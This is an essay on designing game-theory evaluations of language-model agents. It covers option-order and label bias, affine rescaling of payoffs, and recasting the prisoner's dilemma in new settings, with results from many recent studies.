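When a study keeps the order of options fixed, its main result can have two explanations. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play four games for ten rounds, with and without a short message to the other player before each choice. The options were always A and B, in that order, and the payoff lines also stayed in the same order. In the prisoner's dilemma A always meant cooperation, and in all four games both players did better if both chose A than if both chose B. Messages raised the share of A by 18 to 23 percentage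 points in every game. They may have made the models more cooperative, or strengthened a preference for the letter A or for the first option. Scores also rose with messages, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because more choices of A would raise scores in either case. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't counterbalance the labels or the order, and call this an unresolved question.

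Their other main finding, that Qwen 2.5 7B switched between A and B after nearly every round when there were no messages, is easier to defend. In the game Harmony, where A gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, the model switched 99.8 percent of the time and so picked A in 50.1 percent of rounds. As Lorè and colleagues point out, a preference for one letter can't explain this, because the model would have kept choosing that letter. A tendency to avoid the letter it had just used could explain it, but they would have had to change how the prompt presented earlier rounds to test that.

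### How large the effects are now

Most measurements of order effects come from multiple-choice questions, where a known correct answer makes the bias easy to detect. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reordered the options for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that the resulting gaps in accuracy ranged from roughly 13 to 75 percent, depending on the test. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order mattered most when a model was uncertain between its top two or three answers.

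Around the same time, Zheng and colleagues moved the letters independently of the positions and found, according to *GYROval* (2026), that the letters mattered more than the positions. They also developed a correction called PriDe, which reorders the options in a small sample of questions to estimate how much a model favours each letter, then adjusts the model's later answers. PriDe works on the probabilities of the possible answers, so *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a model is available only through a service that returns text.

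The direction of the bias also varied between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models mostly favoured the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. A correction based on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

Newer models show much smaller effects on questions they can answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer in each of four positions and compared each model's best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking them to think step by step reduced the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. According to Li and colleagues, models trained to reason at length before answering are almost unaffected. The researchers kept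 the option letters in alphabetical order, so the gaps combine label bias and position bias. The results also depended on language, and GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on Chinese questions even when it reasoned step by step.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports similar stability on the American law school admission test. Shuffling the answers changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than 2 percentage points.

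These results may understate position bias in decision problems, because models are less likely to choose by position when they can identify the right answer. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models chose between answers to legal questions without seeing the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last of four options 45 percent of the time and the first 7.7 percent. Its accuracy was 12 percent when the correct answer came first and 65 percent when it came last.

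Models may show the same habit in Newcomb's problem, which has no agreed answer, and in the many games with close payoffs, because they may be uncertain what to choose. But the bias can also be small in decisions without a correct answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude scenarios about military escalation, with five options in a random order. Over 29,580 answers, Claude picked the first option 22.1 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The shares differed from equal by a statistically significant amount because the sample was so large, but the difference would barely affect most conclusions. An evaluator can't safely assume that either result applies to a new problem, so it is best to measure the bias on that problem.

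### Repeated games

In a repeated game, the safest approach is to assign one of the four versions to each episode and keep it until the end. Many prompts state the payoffs only once, at the start, so an instruction with the order reversed in round 6 would no longer match them. Changing the order would also make any reference to "the first option" in the history or in the model's own earlier reasoning ambiguous, although a record such as "you picked K" would stay true. There seems to be no published test of how much this confuses models, so the case for a fixed order rests on these arguments.

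Even when the order of options is fixed, a small order bias in round 1 can grow to affect the whole episode, because early choices influence later ones. Comparing complete episodes measures this accumulated effect, but not how much the order influences any one choice.

To isolate the effect on one choice, an evaluator could adapt a method that Lorè and colleagues used to study messages. They took individual decisions from completed games, changed only the latest message, kept the rest of the history fixed and measured the probability of each action again. An evaluator could instead present the same decision in all four versions, changing the names throughout the history whenever their roles change.

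### More than two options

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, five in 120 and ten in more than 3.6 million, so evaluators usually choose a small, balanced set of orders. The simplest method is cyclic rotation, which moves the first option to the end each time. For the options E, G, H and J, the orders are EGHJ, GHJE, HJEG and JEGH. Written one below another, they form a Latin square, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column, so each option appears once in every position.

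Rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours, so G comes straight after E in three of the four orders. If this could matter, the evaluator can add the four rotations of the reversed list, JHGE. Across all eight orders, G comes just before E as often as just after it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used a balanced set of ten orders for models that graded texts on a five-point scale. With the same number of judgments, the balanced set agreed with human graders detectably better than a single fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons and never did worse. The gains came mainly from the models with the strongest position bias.

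A balanced set makes position bias easy to measure but doesn't reduce it. A model that always picks the first option will still do so in every rotation. *DiSCo* (2026), which tests models for cultural preferences, reports that after four rotations, most letters' share of the answers was within 5 percentage points of an equal 25 percent. It takes this as proof that rotation controlled the models' letter preferences, but the result is better evidence that those models had little preference for a letter to begin with.

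*CCD-Bench* (2025) used a Latin square to vary the order of the ten options in each dilemma, which each reflect the values of a different group of cultures. It describes the remaining position bias as negligible, but when models chose the option for Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected without a bias. The share for each position is worth reporting because a summary statistic can make such a difference look smaller than it is.

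The evaluator can also separate names from positions by rotating the two independently. With n options, combining every rotation of the order with every rotation of the names takes n² prompts, and each option appears once with every pairing of name and position. Three options need 9 prompts instead of the 36 in a full crossing, and five need 25 instead of 14,400. With two options, the rotations produce the same four prompts as the full crossing.

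## Rescaling and changing the payoffs

A prisoner's dilemma with new action names and a random order may still have the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, which are also a cue. An evaluator can remove this cue by positive affine rescaling, which replaces every payoff x with ax + b, where a is greater than zero. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos doubled each payoff and added 1 to get 7, 1, 11 and 3. In game theory this is only a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A player who responds only to the payoffs should therefore choose as before, but language models often choose differently in experiments.

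### Why rescaling preserves the decision

Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S. After rescaling, this becomes

q(aR + b) + (1 − q)(aS + b) = a(qR + (1 − q)S) + b,

because the two probabilities add up to 1. In the same way, if defecting had an expected payoff of E, it now has one of aE + b. The difference between the two actions is a times what it was, and because a is positive, whichever action was better still is. This is true for every q, so the player's best response never changes. The Nash equilibria depend only on best responses, so they stay the same too. The argument works equally well with more actions or more players.

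Rescaling also multiplies T − R, R − P and P − S by a, so all three stay positive. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses this to prove that a rescaled prisoner's dilemma is still a prisoner's dilemma.

In repeated play, the best choice depends on more than the ranking of the payoffs. Against a player who cooperates until the first defection, steady cooperation does at least as well as defection when p, the probability of another round, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 under the standard payoffs. Rescaling doesn't change this threshold, because b cancels in the subtractions and a in the division. It also doesn't change (R − P)/(T − S), which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed as an index of how readily people would cooperate.

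| | Standard | 2x + 1 | 7x + 4 | Same ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 11 | 39 | 47 |
| R | 3 | 7 | 25 | 31 |
| P | 1 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (R − P)/(T − S) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.452 |
| (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.457 |

Applying 2x + 1 changes the familiar numbers but keeps their relative spacing, so a model could recover 3, 0, 5 and 1 by subtracting 1 from each payoff and halving the result. The payoffs in the last column keep only the ranking, so no such calculation recovers the standard numbers exactly. In a one-shot game, this makes no difference to a player who follows dominance, since 47 beats 31 and 12 beats 5. It can make a difference in a repeated game. If the game continues with probability 0.48, defecting from the start earns more under the standard payoffs, but steady cooperation earns more under the new ones.

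A careless choice of numbers could do more damage by making mutual cooperation no longer the best the players could do together, even if the ranking of the payoffs stayed the same. In the standard game, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. If the evaluator raised T from 47 to 60 in the last column, taking turns would average 32.5 and cooperation only 31.

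Outside the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the ranking of the payoffs may not preserve even the one-shot decision. For example, a stag hunt might give each player 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and should choose hare. Raising the 4 to 10 keeps the ranking but raises the expected payoff from stag to 5, making stag the better choice. Evaluators sometimes change the right choice deliberately to test a model, but doing so is a mistake when the aim is only to disguise the problem.

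An unusual multiplier is usually the better solution. Multiplying the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 7 and adding 4 gives 39, 25, 11 and 4, which look about as unfamiliar as 47, 31, 12 and 5 and leave the game unchanged. Multiplying by 10 is much less effective, because 50, 30, 10 and 0 are still recognizably the standard payoffs. Multiplication alone also leaves a payoff of zero at zero.

### Where the invariance fails

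The proof applies to utilities, which measure how much a player values outcomes and gambles between them. Utilities have no natural unit or zero point. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) reports that Hammond used the expected utility theorem to show that two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a positive affine transformation.

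Rescaling payoffs in dollars can change the right choice for a risk-averse player, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose the utility of x dollars is the square root of x. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars, cooperation in the repeated game requires a continuation probability of at least 0.408. With 11, 7, 3 and 1 dollars, it requires 0.423. A player who puts the probability at 0.415 should therefore cooperate in the first game and defect in the second. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is unaffected, because more money is still better and defection still dominates, but rescaling can affect problems with real gambles and Newcomb's problem, with its two very different sums. Evaluators can largely avoid this difficulty by stating payoffs in points and telling the model to maximise its expected total.

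Adding a constant to every payoff can turn losses into gains, or gains into losses. Subtracting 3 from the standard payoffs changes mutual defection from a gain of 1 to a loss of 2. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight, and a model trained on human writing may do the same. The issue arises whenever an evaluator converts prison sentences into points. Penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 years correspond to utilities of 0, −2, −6 and −10, and adding 10 to each gives rewards of 10, 8, 4 and 0. The two games are strategically identical, but every loss except the worst is now a gain.

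Adding a constant to every payoff also matters when the players' choices affect how many rounds they play. If a player can leave the game, or if a defection ends it, 10 extra points per round are a reason to keep playing. The constant cancelled in the repeated game above only because p did not depend on what the players did.

Rescaling only one player's payoffs preserves best responses, since each player compares only their own payoffs. But if the evaluator doubles only the other player's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives the model 3 and the other player 6, which may seem unfair. Mutual cooperation also no longer has the highest total, as it does under the standard payoffs. Its total is 9, but the total is 10 if the model cooperates and the other player defects. A model that wanted the highest total would still cooperate, but it would now prefer the other player to defect. Using the same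 a and b for both players avoids these problems.

Tewolde's main theorem covers transformations that calculate each new payoff only from the same player's old payoff in the same outcome. Among these, only positive affine transformations preserve the equilibria of every game. The definition of positive affine here allows each player a separate multiplier and a constant that depends on what the other players do. An evaluator could therefore add 10 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player defects, giving T = 5, R = 3, P = 11 and S = 10. Defection still dominates, but both players now do better from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation, so the dilemma is gone. A disguise should therefore use the same constant in every cell, because preserving best responses is not enough.

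Any other amount in the prompt has to change with the payoffs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives the example of MATE, a method in which agents exchange reward tokens of a fixed size. For mutual cooperation to be rational, the token must be worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. Under the standard payoffs, a token worth 1 is just enough. After each payoff x is changed to 2x + 1, P − S is 2, so a token worth 1 is too small. An evaluator should multiply tokens, fines and fees by a but not add b, because these amounts are differences between payoffs.

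Scale can also matter to a player who sometimes makes mistakes. In a common model of noisy choice, the probability of picking the better action is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its advantage in expected payoff. With an advantage of 1 point, the player picks the better action 73 percent of the time, and doubling the payoffs raises this to 88 percent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to a population whose members tend to copy more successful players. When the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by 0.01, about 27 percent of the population always defects in the long run, compared with almost everyone when they are multiplied by 100.

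### Stakes in experiments on people

Researchers have often tested whether people cooperate less when more money is at stake, and the results are mixed. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) reviews several of these experiments. In 1968 Aranoff and Tedeschi found more defection at higher stakes among 216 participants. In 2016 Yamagishi and colleagues had 162 Japanese students play 30 one-shot games for 100, 200 or 400 yen, and also found less cooperation as the stakes rose. But Messé (1971) found no significant effect of reward level in a repeated game.

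Television game shows have provided much larger stakes. List found that the size of the stakes had no important effect on cooperation in the American show *Friend or Foe?*, while two studies of the British show *Golden Balls* found less cooperation when more money was at stake. Neither show's game is quite a prisoner's dilemma, because a player gains nothing by defecting against a defector.

Raising the stakes tends to have modest effects in other games as well. According to Huynh and colleagues, when stakes rise, contributions to a public good change little and people dividing a sum of money offer a slightly smaller share. Responders reject fewer offers when the sums are very large, and risk aversion increases with the size of real payoffs.

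Most of these experiments changed how much money people could win, whereas rescaling is supposed to change only the unit. Furlong and Opfer (2009), in *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*, came closer to testing the unit. They reported that people cooperated more when a reward of 3 dollars was stated as 300 cents, which suggests that people were comparing the numbers rather than the amounts of money. Economists who repeated the experiment in 2013 could not reproduce the result, so it is weak evidence about people, but the design is still useful for testing models.

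### What models do when the payoffs change scale

Polachek and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro a version of the Yamagishi experiment. Each player received 100, 200 or 400 yen and either kept it or gave it to the other player, who received double. The prompts presented all three stakes in one of four orders. Every model cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. With the orders combined, GPT-3.5 and Gemini appeared to cooperate slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, while GPT-4 showed no clear difference. These models are long out of date, but the order effect is a good reason to test each stake in a separate run.

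The most detailed evidence comes from Huynh and colleagues (2026), who had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The models were supposed to minimise their penalties. A player who defected against a cooperator received a penalty of 0, and one who cooperated against a defector received 10. Players each received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. Option A always meant defection and Option B cooperation. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000 and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

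Each model played 200 games at each scale, and the five models made 200,000 decisions in total. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, with the multiplier in brackets, and the difference between the two rates in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range, all languages | Range, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) | 8.1 | 13.6 |
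| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) | 19.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) | 63.6 | 85.5 |

Ten measured rates will differ somewhat by chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, chance would typically put the highest and lowest about 5 points apart, so a range of 8.1 points is a small effect. To test for chance, Huynh and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. The shuffled data very rarely produced ranges as large as the real ones, even for Claude. The English figures vary more by chance because they rest on only 40 games per scale, but the ranges for GPT, Gemini and Grok are far too large to dismiss.

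Rescaling the payoffs shifted cooperation in different directions for different models. GPT and Grok cooperated much less at the smallest scale than at most larger ones, while Gemini and Qwen cooperated somewhat less at the largest scales than at the smallest. Some of these changes cancel out when all five models are averaged, so the average has a range of 15.4 points, while the individual models' ranges have a mean of 24.9. Evaluators should therefore report scale effects for each model separately.

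The rates for Chinese and Arabic are hard to interpret because those two prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. If a model followed that instruction literally, Option B would be the dominant action and mutual A the better joint outcome, so A and B would swap roles. Huynh and colleagues kept the wording to follow published templates, and they compare scales only within a language. The English results show that the scale effect doesn't depend on this mistake.

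The researchers assembled the data in August and September 2026. None of the five models was among the strongest available then, and the version of Grok they used does not reason before answering. The results may not hold for models that work through the payoffs at length.

The same group had run a smaller experiment, published in December 2025 as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025). They multiplied the same payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10 and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. They report that defection was very frequent at 0.1, but only GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank. Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no consistent pattern. The paper describes the numbers as rewards when it defines the game but as penalties when it gives the results, which would reverse the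 meaning of the two options. The results make sense only if the numbers were penalties.

The two studies aren't fully independent evidence, because they come from the same research group and use the same software framework and base game. They don't share data, since no model appears in both. However, an earlier version of the 2026 paper used the same three models and multipliers as the December study, so those two may well overlap. That version concluded that higher stakes made models more cooperative, which the larger experiment does not support as a general rule.

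### What a scale effect shows

A model that changes its choices after rescaling is responding to something other than the strategic structure. This may be the size of the numbers, the stakes they imply or the absence of the standard payoffs.

The 2026 experiment can't separate the effect of number size from that of stakes, because both changed together. The penalties represented years in prison, so each prisoner would serve about a week for mutual cooperation at a multiplier of 0.01, and 2,000 years at 1,000. A model might reasonably treat these as different situations. Huynh and colleagues doubt that the models simply imitate people's responses to stakes, because the effects in people are smaller and appear when sums are large relative to income. Much of the change in the models came at multipliers of 1 or below.

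Noisy choice also poorly explains the largest effects. Grok cooperated 27 percent of the time at small payoff scales and 91 percent at large ones. If larger payoffs only reduced mistakes, a model that cooperated less than half the time at small scales should cooperate even less as payoffs grow.

Some models may have misread the game at the smallest scales. Above a multiplier of 0.1, Gemini cooperated 22 points more when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. At 0.1 and below, where no penalty was larger than 1, it cooperated 46 points less. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar reversal. Mistaking small penalties for rewards would produce this pattern, because the cooperative option would then be A. In the December study, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently made this mistake in Vietnamese at a multiplier of 0.1. Neither study tests the explanation directly, and Qwen and Grok cooperated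 more under the selfish instruction at every scale. Huynh and colleagues suggest that these two may have thought "cooperative" meant cooperating with the interrogators.

One of the ten scales happens to provide a rough test of whether a model recognises the textbook matrix. At a multiplier of 0.5, each player gets a penalty of 3 if both pick A and 1 if both pick B. If their choices differ, the player who picked A gets 0 and the other gets 5. These are the numbers of the textbook matrix, with A in the place of Cooperate and B in the place of Defect. But here they are penalties, so A is defection and B is cooperation. A model that recognised the matrix but overlooked that the numbers were penalties might pick A in order to cooperate, and the researchers would record a defection.

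For four of the five models, the cooperation rate at a multiplier of 0.5 lay between the rates at 0.25 and 1, with no sign of a special response. Grok's rate fell to 63 percent, from about 81 percent at both neighbouring multipliers, and it fell in all five languages. This dip is weak evidence that Grok recognised the matrix. Its rate also fell to 65 percent at a multiplier of 100, compared with 88 and 87 percent at the neighbouring multipliers, although the payoffs there (0, 200, 600 and 1,000) are not especially familiar.

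The three larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment kept cooperating after the rescaling, so their cooperation also seemed to depend little on the standard numbers.

Huynh and colleagues ruled out the number of decimal places as an explanation, at least for Gemini. Writing the payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by only about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by 9.6 points. For most models, the effect also appeared in the first round, before there was any history to respond to. Grok's first choices varied by 76 points across the scales.

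An evaluator could separate the three explanations with four versions of a one-shot game. The baseline uses a matrix without the standard numbers, and each other version mainly changes one feature.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | What changes from the baseline |
|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 and 1 dollars | Baseline |
| 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars | The standard numbers appear |
| 600, 400, 200 and 100 cents | The numbers are larger, but the stakes are the same |
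| 6, 4, 2 and 1 thousand dollars | The stakes are larger, but the numbers are the same |

All four versions are positive affine rescalings of one another, so a player who follows dominance should defect in each. If a model's choices change only in the second version, recognition is the most likely explanation, although the payoff of zero could also have an effect. Huynh and colleagues propose another version without numbers, which would describe each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome".

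For an ordinary disguise, whole-number multipliers above 1 are the safest choice because the models were erratic with fractions. For each episode, a program can randomly draw a multiplier (for example, from 2 to 9) and a constant (from 1 to 9), and save them with the action names and option order. If the evaluator also wants to measure the effect of scale, using a few fixed scales equally often is better.

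Evaluators need that measurement before they can interpret other changes. Suppose an evaluator renames the actions and doubles the payoffs at the same time, and the cooperation rate rises by 10 points. Doubling the payoffs could by itself explain the rise, because in the 2026 experiment Grok's rate rose by 10 points when the multiplier went from 1 to 2 and the action names stayed the same.

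## Moving the problem to another setting

Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs under two names, the Community Game and the Wall Street Game. People cooperated more in the Community Game. A player who follows dominance and cares only about their own points has no reason to respond to the name. But many people will cooperate if they expect the other player to, and they probably took the name as a hint about what others would do.

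To move a problem to another setting, an evaluator replaces its whole story while trying to keep the decision the same. For example, the prison story in the prisoner's dilemma might become one about two firms setting prices. This is the riskiest of the four surface changes because it is the hardest to check. After renaming, reordering or rescaling, the evaluator can reverse the change mechanically and confirm that the original problem comes back. A new story can't be checked this way, because readers supply facts that the text leaves out. They expect neighbours to be considerate and rival firms to compete, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned the same expectations. A new setting can therefore remove the cue of the prison story but introduce another that favours a particular answer. It may also fail to hide the problem, as when models recognised tic-tac-toe in a game about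 picking numbers.

### Building a setting

The evaluator starts by listing the players, their actions, what each player knows, when they choose and what they receive. They then look for a situation with the same list. For a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two farms that share a well would work:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Two farms |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two, in identical positions | Two farms of the same size |
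| Actions | Cooperate or defect | Set the pump to G or M |
| Information | Both know the payoffs, but not the other's choice | Both know the possible harvests, but not the other's setting |
| Timing | One simultaneous choice | Both set their pumps this evening, for the last time |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 39, 25, 11 and 4 sacks of grain |

The harvests are the standard payoffs multiplied by 7, plus 4. They also fit the story, because overusing a well should reduce the farms' combined harvest, which is 50 sacks if both farms choose G, 43 if only one chooses M and 22 if both do. If the payoffs made no sense in the setting, the model might ignore them or look for a trick.

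The prompt might read:

> You run one of two farms of the same size that pump water from the same well. This evening each farm sets its pump to G or M without knowing the other's choice. If both choose G, each farm harvests 25 sacks of grain. If both choose M, each harvests 11. If they choose differently, the farm on G harvests 4 sacks and the farm on M harvests 39. The well closes for good after tonight, and the two farms will have no further dealings. Your aim is to harvest as many sacks as you can. Which setting do you choose? Reply with one letter, G or M.

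The prompt doesn't call G careful pumping or M heavy pumping, since those words would suggest that one choice is more responsible. It includes the sentence about the well closing because neighbours who share a well would normally expect to deal with each other again.

### Auditing the story

Suppose the evaluator replaces that sentence with the more natural "Both farms depend on this well every summer." The harvests are the same, but the farms now face the same choice every year. As with the standard payoffs, steady cooperation can do at least as well as defection if the chance of another summer is at least 50%. G is now a reasonable choice, and the evaluator would be wrong to count it as a failure to see dominance.

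Other sentences can change the game just as easily:

| Added sentence | Added fact | Why G may become the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| "The village will hear what each farm chose." | Reputation | Choosing M could have costs later |
| "The district fines farms that use M." | Law | The fine reduces the payoff from M |
| "Your sister runs the other farm." | Family or friendship | The other farm's harvest now matters too |
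| "Both farms follow the same planning software." | Correlated choices | The farms will probably choose alike, and 25 is more than 11 |

The size of the effect depends on details that the story may not give. A farm gains 14 sacks by choosing M over G if the other farm chooses G, and 7 if the other chooses M. With a fine worth 5 sacks, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, while a fine worth 20 makes G better whatever the other farm does. With a fine worth 10, each farm does best by choosing the opposite of the other, so the game becomes Snowdrift, also known as Chicken.

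The sister's farm works in a similar way. Suppose the model values each sack she harvests as much as w sacks of its own. If she chooses G, then G is worth 25 + 25w to the model and M is worth 39 + 4w, so G is better when w is above 2/3. If she chooses M, the model does better with G when w is above 1/4. A model that cared about her harvest three-quarters as much as its own should choose G whichever she chooses.

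A story can involve correlated choices without mentioning a copy of the model, so the correlation is easy to overlook. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

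To audit a story, the evaluator can check which item on the original list each sentence supplies. A sentence that supplies none should usually be cut. The evaluator also has to consider what readers will assume without being told, and rule it out where necessary. Finally, the evaluator can give the story to someone who doesn't know which problem it disguises and ask them to write out the five-part list. If they add a future meeting or a duty to share, a model might do the same.

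### How much one sentence can change

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how carefully evaluators need to do this. The models played a bare prisoner's dilemma between two "agents", with the options L and R and the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The standard prompt described an interaction "over several rounds". Other versions added a single sentence about the model's goal. A one-shot version left out all mention of rounds and ruled out further interaction. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated in the first or only round.

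| Version | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rounds, nothing added | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One-shot | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Told to outscore the other agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Three of the five models switched from always cooperating to never cooperating when the future rounds were removed. This is sensible because defection dominates in a one-shot game, but it means that a story that merely hints at future dealings could reverse a model's answer. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in both versions. It may have failed to distinguish them, but the cooperative option was always labelled L and always came first, so a bias toward that letter or position could also have contributed.

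Adding the instruction "Maximize your own number of points" had a similar effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, even though the standard prompt already stated that the final reward was the model's total number of points. The models apparently took the extra sentence as a sign of how they should play, rather than as a repetition of the goal.

Trying to get more points than the other agent changes the payoffs. If only the difference in points counts, players who make the same choice both get 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. Defection then dominates and mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection, so players have no reason to cooperate even in a long game. An evaluator may make this change by accident when describing two firms as rivals trying to beat each other.

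Models sometimes respond more strongly to a mention of timing than to its details. Pal and colleagues also told the models the probability that the game would end after each round. As this probability rose from 1 to 50 percent, Claude's choices stayed the same, while Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round. In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models cooperated to the end.

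### Five settings in 2023 and 2024

The best-known test of settings on language models is *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024). Lorè and Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all 20 combinations of four games and five settings, with 300 runs per combination. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift, the stag hunt and Harmony, where cooperation is the dominant strategy. Depending on the setting, the model was a chief executive meeting another chief executive, an industry leader discussing environmental rules, a diplomat at a summit, an employee competing with a teammate for promotion, or one of two friends choosing a code of conduct.

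GPT-3.5 responded more to the setting than to the game and tended to defect. It often defected even in Harmony, where defecting always lowers a player's score. GPT-4 responded more to the game. In most settings, including the business meeting, it mainly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift and mainly cooperated in the other two games. But when the players were friends, it cooperated in all four games. Llama 2 distinguished the games more finely than GPT-4 did, but the setting also influenced it more.

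The prompts printed in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, the 2023 preprint of the study, would fail the audit above, so the swing between business and friendship may not be a pure effect of setting. In the business story, the model's goal is the largest profit for its firm. In the friendship story, its goal is the choice "most beneficial" for the friendship and in line with its personal values, and both friends want to preserve the friendship. The points supposedly measure this benefit, yet a player gets the most points, 10, by defecting against a friend who cooperates. A model could reasonably treat the story and the points as contradictory and follow the story.

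The environmental story also changes the goal. Its points measure the company's public image as well as its interests, and smaller firms may copy its policy. GPT-4 cooperated significantly more in the prisoner's dilemma under the friendship and environmental stories than under the other three, and Llama 2 also cooperated most under those two. In the other three stories, the points measure only profit, promotion prospects or national advantage. Much of the apparent effect of setting in these two models could therefore come from the stated goal. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it cooperated relatively little under the environmental story.

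Caring about the other player's points wouldn't fully explain GPT-4's behaviour either. In this prisoner's dilemma, T is 10, R is 5, P is 3 and S is 2, so mutual cooperation produces 10 points in total, but a lone defection produces 12. A player who wanted the highest total should defect if they expect the other to cooperate. GPT-4 cooperated every time, so the story's emphasis on harmony probably influenced its choice more than either player's score. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasons, GPT-4's explanation was that a choice made only once was a significant sign of trust between friends, although a one-shot game is usually thought to give less reason to cooperate. They caution that such explanations may not match how the model reached its choice.

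Even with the new stories, GPT-4 often called other games a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because that game is so common in training text. It gave the name to a stag hunt between two chief executives, but the mistake did no harm there because GPT-4 still recommended cooperation. A model that labels every two-player story a prisoner's dilemma could also apply the standard answer to that dilemma in games where it is wrong.

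All three models are now only of historical interest, and cooperation has changed a lot between generations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's. No one seems to have published a repeat of the five settings on current models. The closest newer test may be *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), in which Backmann and colleagues put the repeated prisoner's dilemma into morally charged situations. According to Pal and colleagues, none of the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, consistently behaved morally.

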